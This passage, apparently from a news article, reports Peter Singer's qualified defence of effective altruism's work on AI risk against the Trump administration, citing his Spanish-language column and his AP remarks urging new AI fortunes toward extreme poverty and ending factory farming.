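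Singer defends the part of the movement that the administration dislikes most, its work on AI, but with reservations. In his newspaper column *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he says he has often argued that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction from AI. He nevertheless wants governments to control AI because it could do enormous harm without killing everyone, a problem he no longer considers distant. When AP asked him about the new fortunes from AI, he said he hoped their owners would seriously consider spending them on the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty and on ending factory farming.
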